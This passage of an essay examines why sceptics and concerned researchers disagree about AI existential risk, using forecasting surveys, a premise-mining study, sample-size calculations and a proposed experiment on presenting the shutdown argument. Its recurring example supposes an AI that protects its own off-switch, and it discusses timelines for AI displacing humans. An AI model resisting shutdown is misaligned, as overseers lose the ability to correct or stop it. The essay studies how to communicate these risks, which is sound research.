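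Different timelines explain some of the remaining disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median sceptic gave 2450 as the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant gave 2045. A listener who gives a tiny probability of catastrophe by 2100 may therefore accept the shutdown argument but expect the danger much later.

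The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so conversions were unlikely. Opponents in other disputes do sometimes change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of 29 scholars said that they or their opponent had updated their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. All 29 had finished their projects, so the figures exclude pairs who gave up.

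### Causes or values?

Sceptics may understand the argument but care about different things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tested this on interviews released between 2018 and March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, a technology show. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and found 7,526 pairs with contradictory conclusions. They then looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a conflict that would remain even if any other conflict in the pair were resolved.

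| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a population of good AI systems could make a disaster recoverable.

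The disagreement about extinction therefore seems to be mostly about causes and predictions. The method can detect disputes about values, since these made up about a third of the disagreements over AI companions. However, speakers often leave their values unstated, and the language models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises. Podcast guests also aren't a random sample of researchers. A presenter will still meet people who make the distraction argument, which is about priorities.

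A causal disagreement can also be a misunderstanding. Some optimists argued that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to cause existential harm because it is designed rather than evolved. Koçak and colleagues correctly treat this as a causal claim. But a listener who offers it as a reply to the shutdown argument is making Anna's mistake, so the presenter still has to ask the listener to restate the argument.

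Koçak and colleagues cite the forecasting project as independent support for their conclusion, and it does support the claim that the dispute isn't mainly moral. But Rosenberg and colleagues also found a disagreement about what counts as good evidence. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations. This disagreement doesn't fit neatly under causes, forecasts, facts or values. If a listener distrusts long arguments in general, a presenter will do better with a well-controlled experiment than with another argument.

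### What a sound test would need

None of these studies shows whether translating the shutdown argument into a discipline's own terms works better than presenting the traditional version. Field's reading test assigned texts at random, but only about 22 people read each one.

Suppose 45% of listeners accept the traditional version and 60% accept the translated one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

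n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170 people.

In this formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The largest subfield group in Gates's interviews had 25 people, and a study with two groups of that size would detect the difference only about one time in five. Showing that translation helps one field more than another requires even more people. If translation raises acceptance by 15 points in one field and has no effect in the other, researchers need about 340 people for each version in each field.

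A reasonable design for two subfields, such as computer vision and reinforcement learning, would go like this:

1. Invite people to a study about AI, without mentioning shutdown, and record their views on AI risk.
2. Within each subfield, randomly give each person the traditional version, the translated version or a text of similar length on another AI topic.
3. Give everyone the same one-sentence statement of the shutdown argument. Ask them to restate the reasoning behind it, apply it to unfamiliar cases, say which premises they accept and estimate the same probabilities as before.
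4. Six months later, repeat the questions and ask what they have read, written or worked on since.

People who don't know which text a participant received should score the restatements. The follow-up should also count both actions that support the argument and actions that oppose it, since a participant who writes a good criticism of the argument has engaged with it. Gates followed up after five months and asked participants about their beliefs and work, but didn't test what they remembered.

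Three groups of 170 in each of two subfields make 1,020 people. If 30% drop out before the follow-up, the researchers must start with about 1,460. AI Impacts got a 15% response rate by offering $50. With the same payment and response rate, the study would need roughly 9,700 invitations and $73,000 in payments. That sample would be large enough to compare the versions within each subfield, but not to compare the size of the effect between subfields.

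Participants should read or watch the material alone. People who hear a talk together influence one another, so a room of 20 provides less information than 20 separate listeners. If the correlation between answers within a room is 0.05, the study needs 1.95 times as many participants (1 + 19 × 0.05).

The researchers should also resist the temptation to compare only the people who understood. Suppose 100 people read each version, with these invented results:

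| Version | Understood | Accepted, among those who understood | Accepted, among those who didn't | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 40 | 28 (70%) | 10 of 60 | 38% |
| Translated | 80 | 44 (55%) | 4 of 20 | 48% |

The translated version raised acceptance overall but had lower acceptance among listeners who understood the argument. Because it was clearer, it may have helped more sceptics understand the argument and then reject it for good reasons. The main comparison should therefore include everyone in each group, not only those who understood.

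The test should also include a case where the conclusion doesn't follow, such as the coffee robot with a 2% chance of shutdown and a penalty of 0.05. A good explanation should make people more likely to accept the argument where it works and to reject it in this case.

A presentation's effect may partly fade within months, but it doesn't have to. According to *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, earlier work found that a personalised conversation with an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Those conversations addressed each person's own reasons, which a standard text can't do. A later experiment could compare a fixed presentation with one that addresses the point on which the listener's disagreement depends, as long as the presenter is also free to concede that the listener is right.

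A presenter can't reliably measure persuasion with a single audience of 40, but can still learn which step of the explanation failed, for example by handing out the two questions about the robot that has finished its delivery. If 15 people answer that the robot would protect its switch even with nothing left to do, the presenter needs to explain that step better next time, even if the talk was well received.
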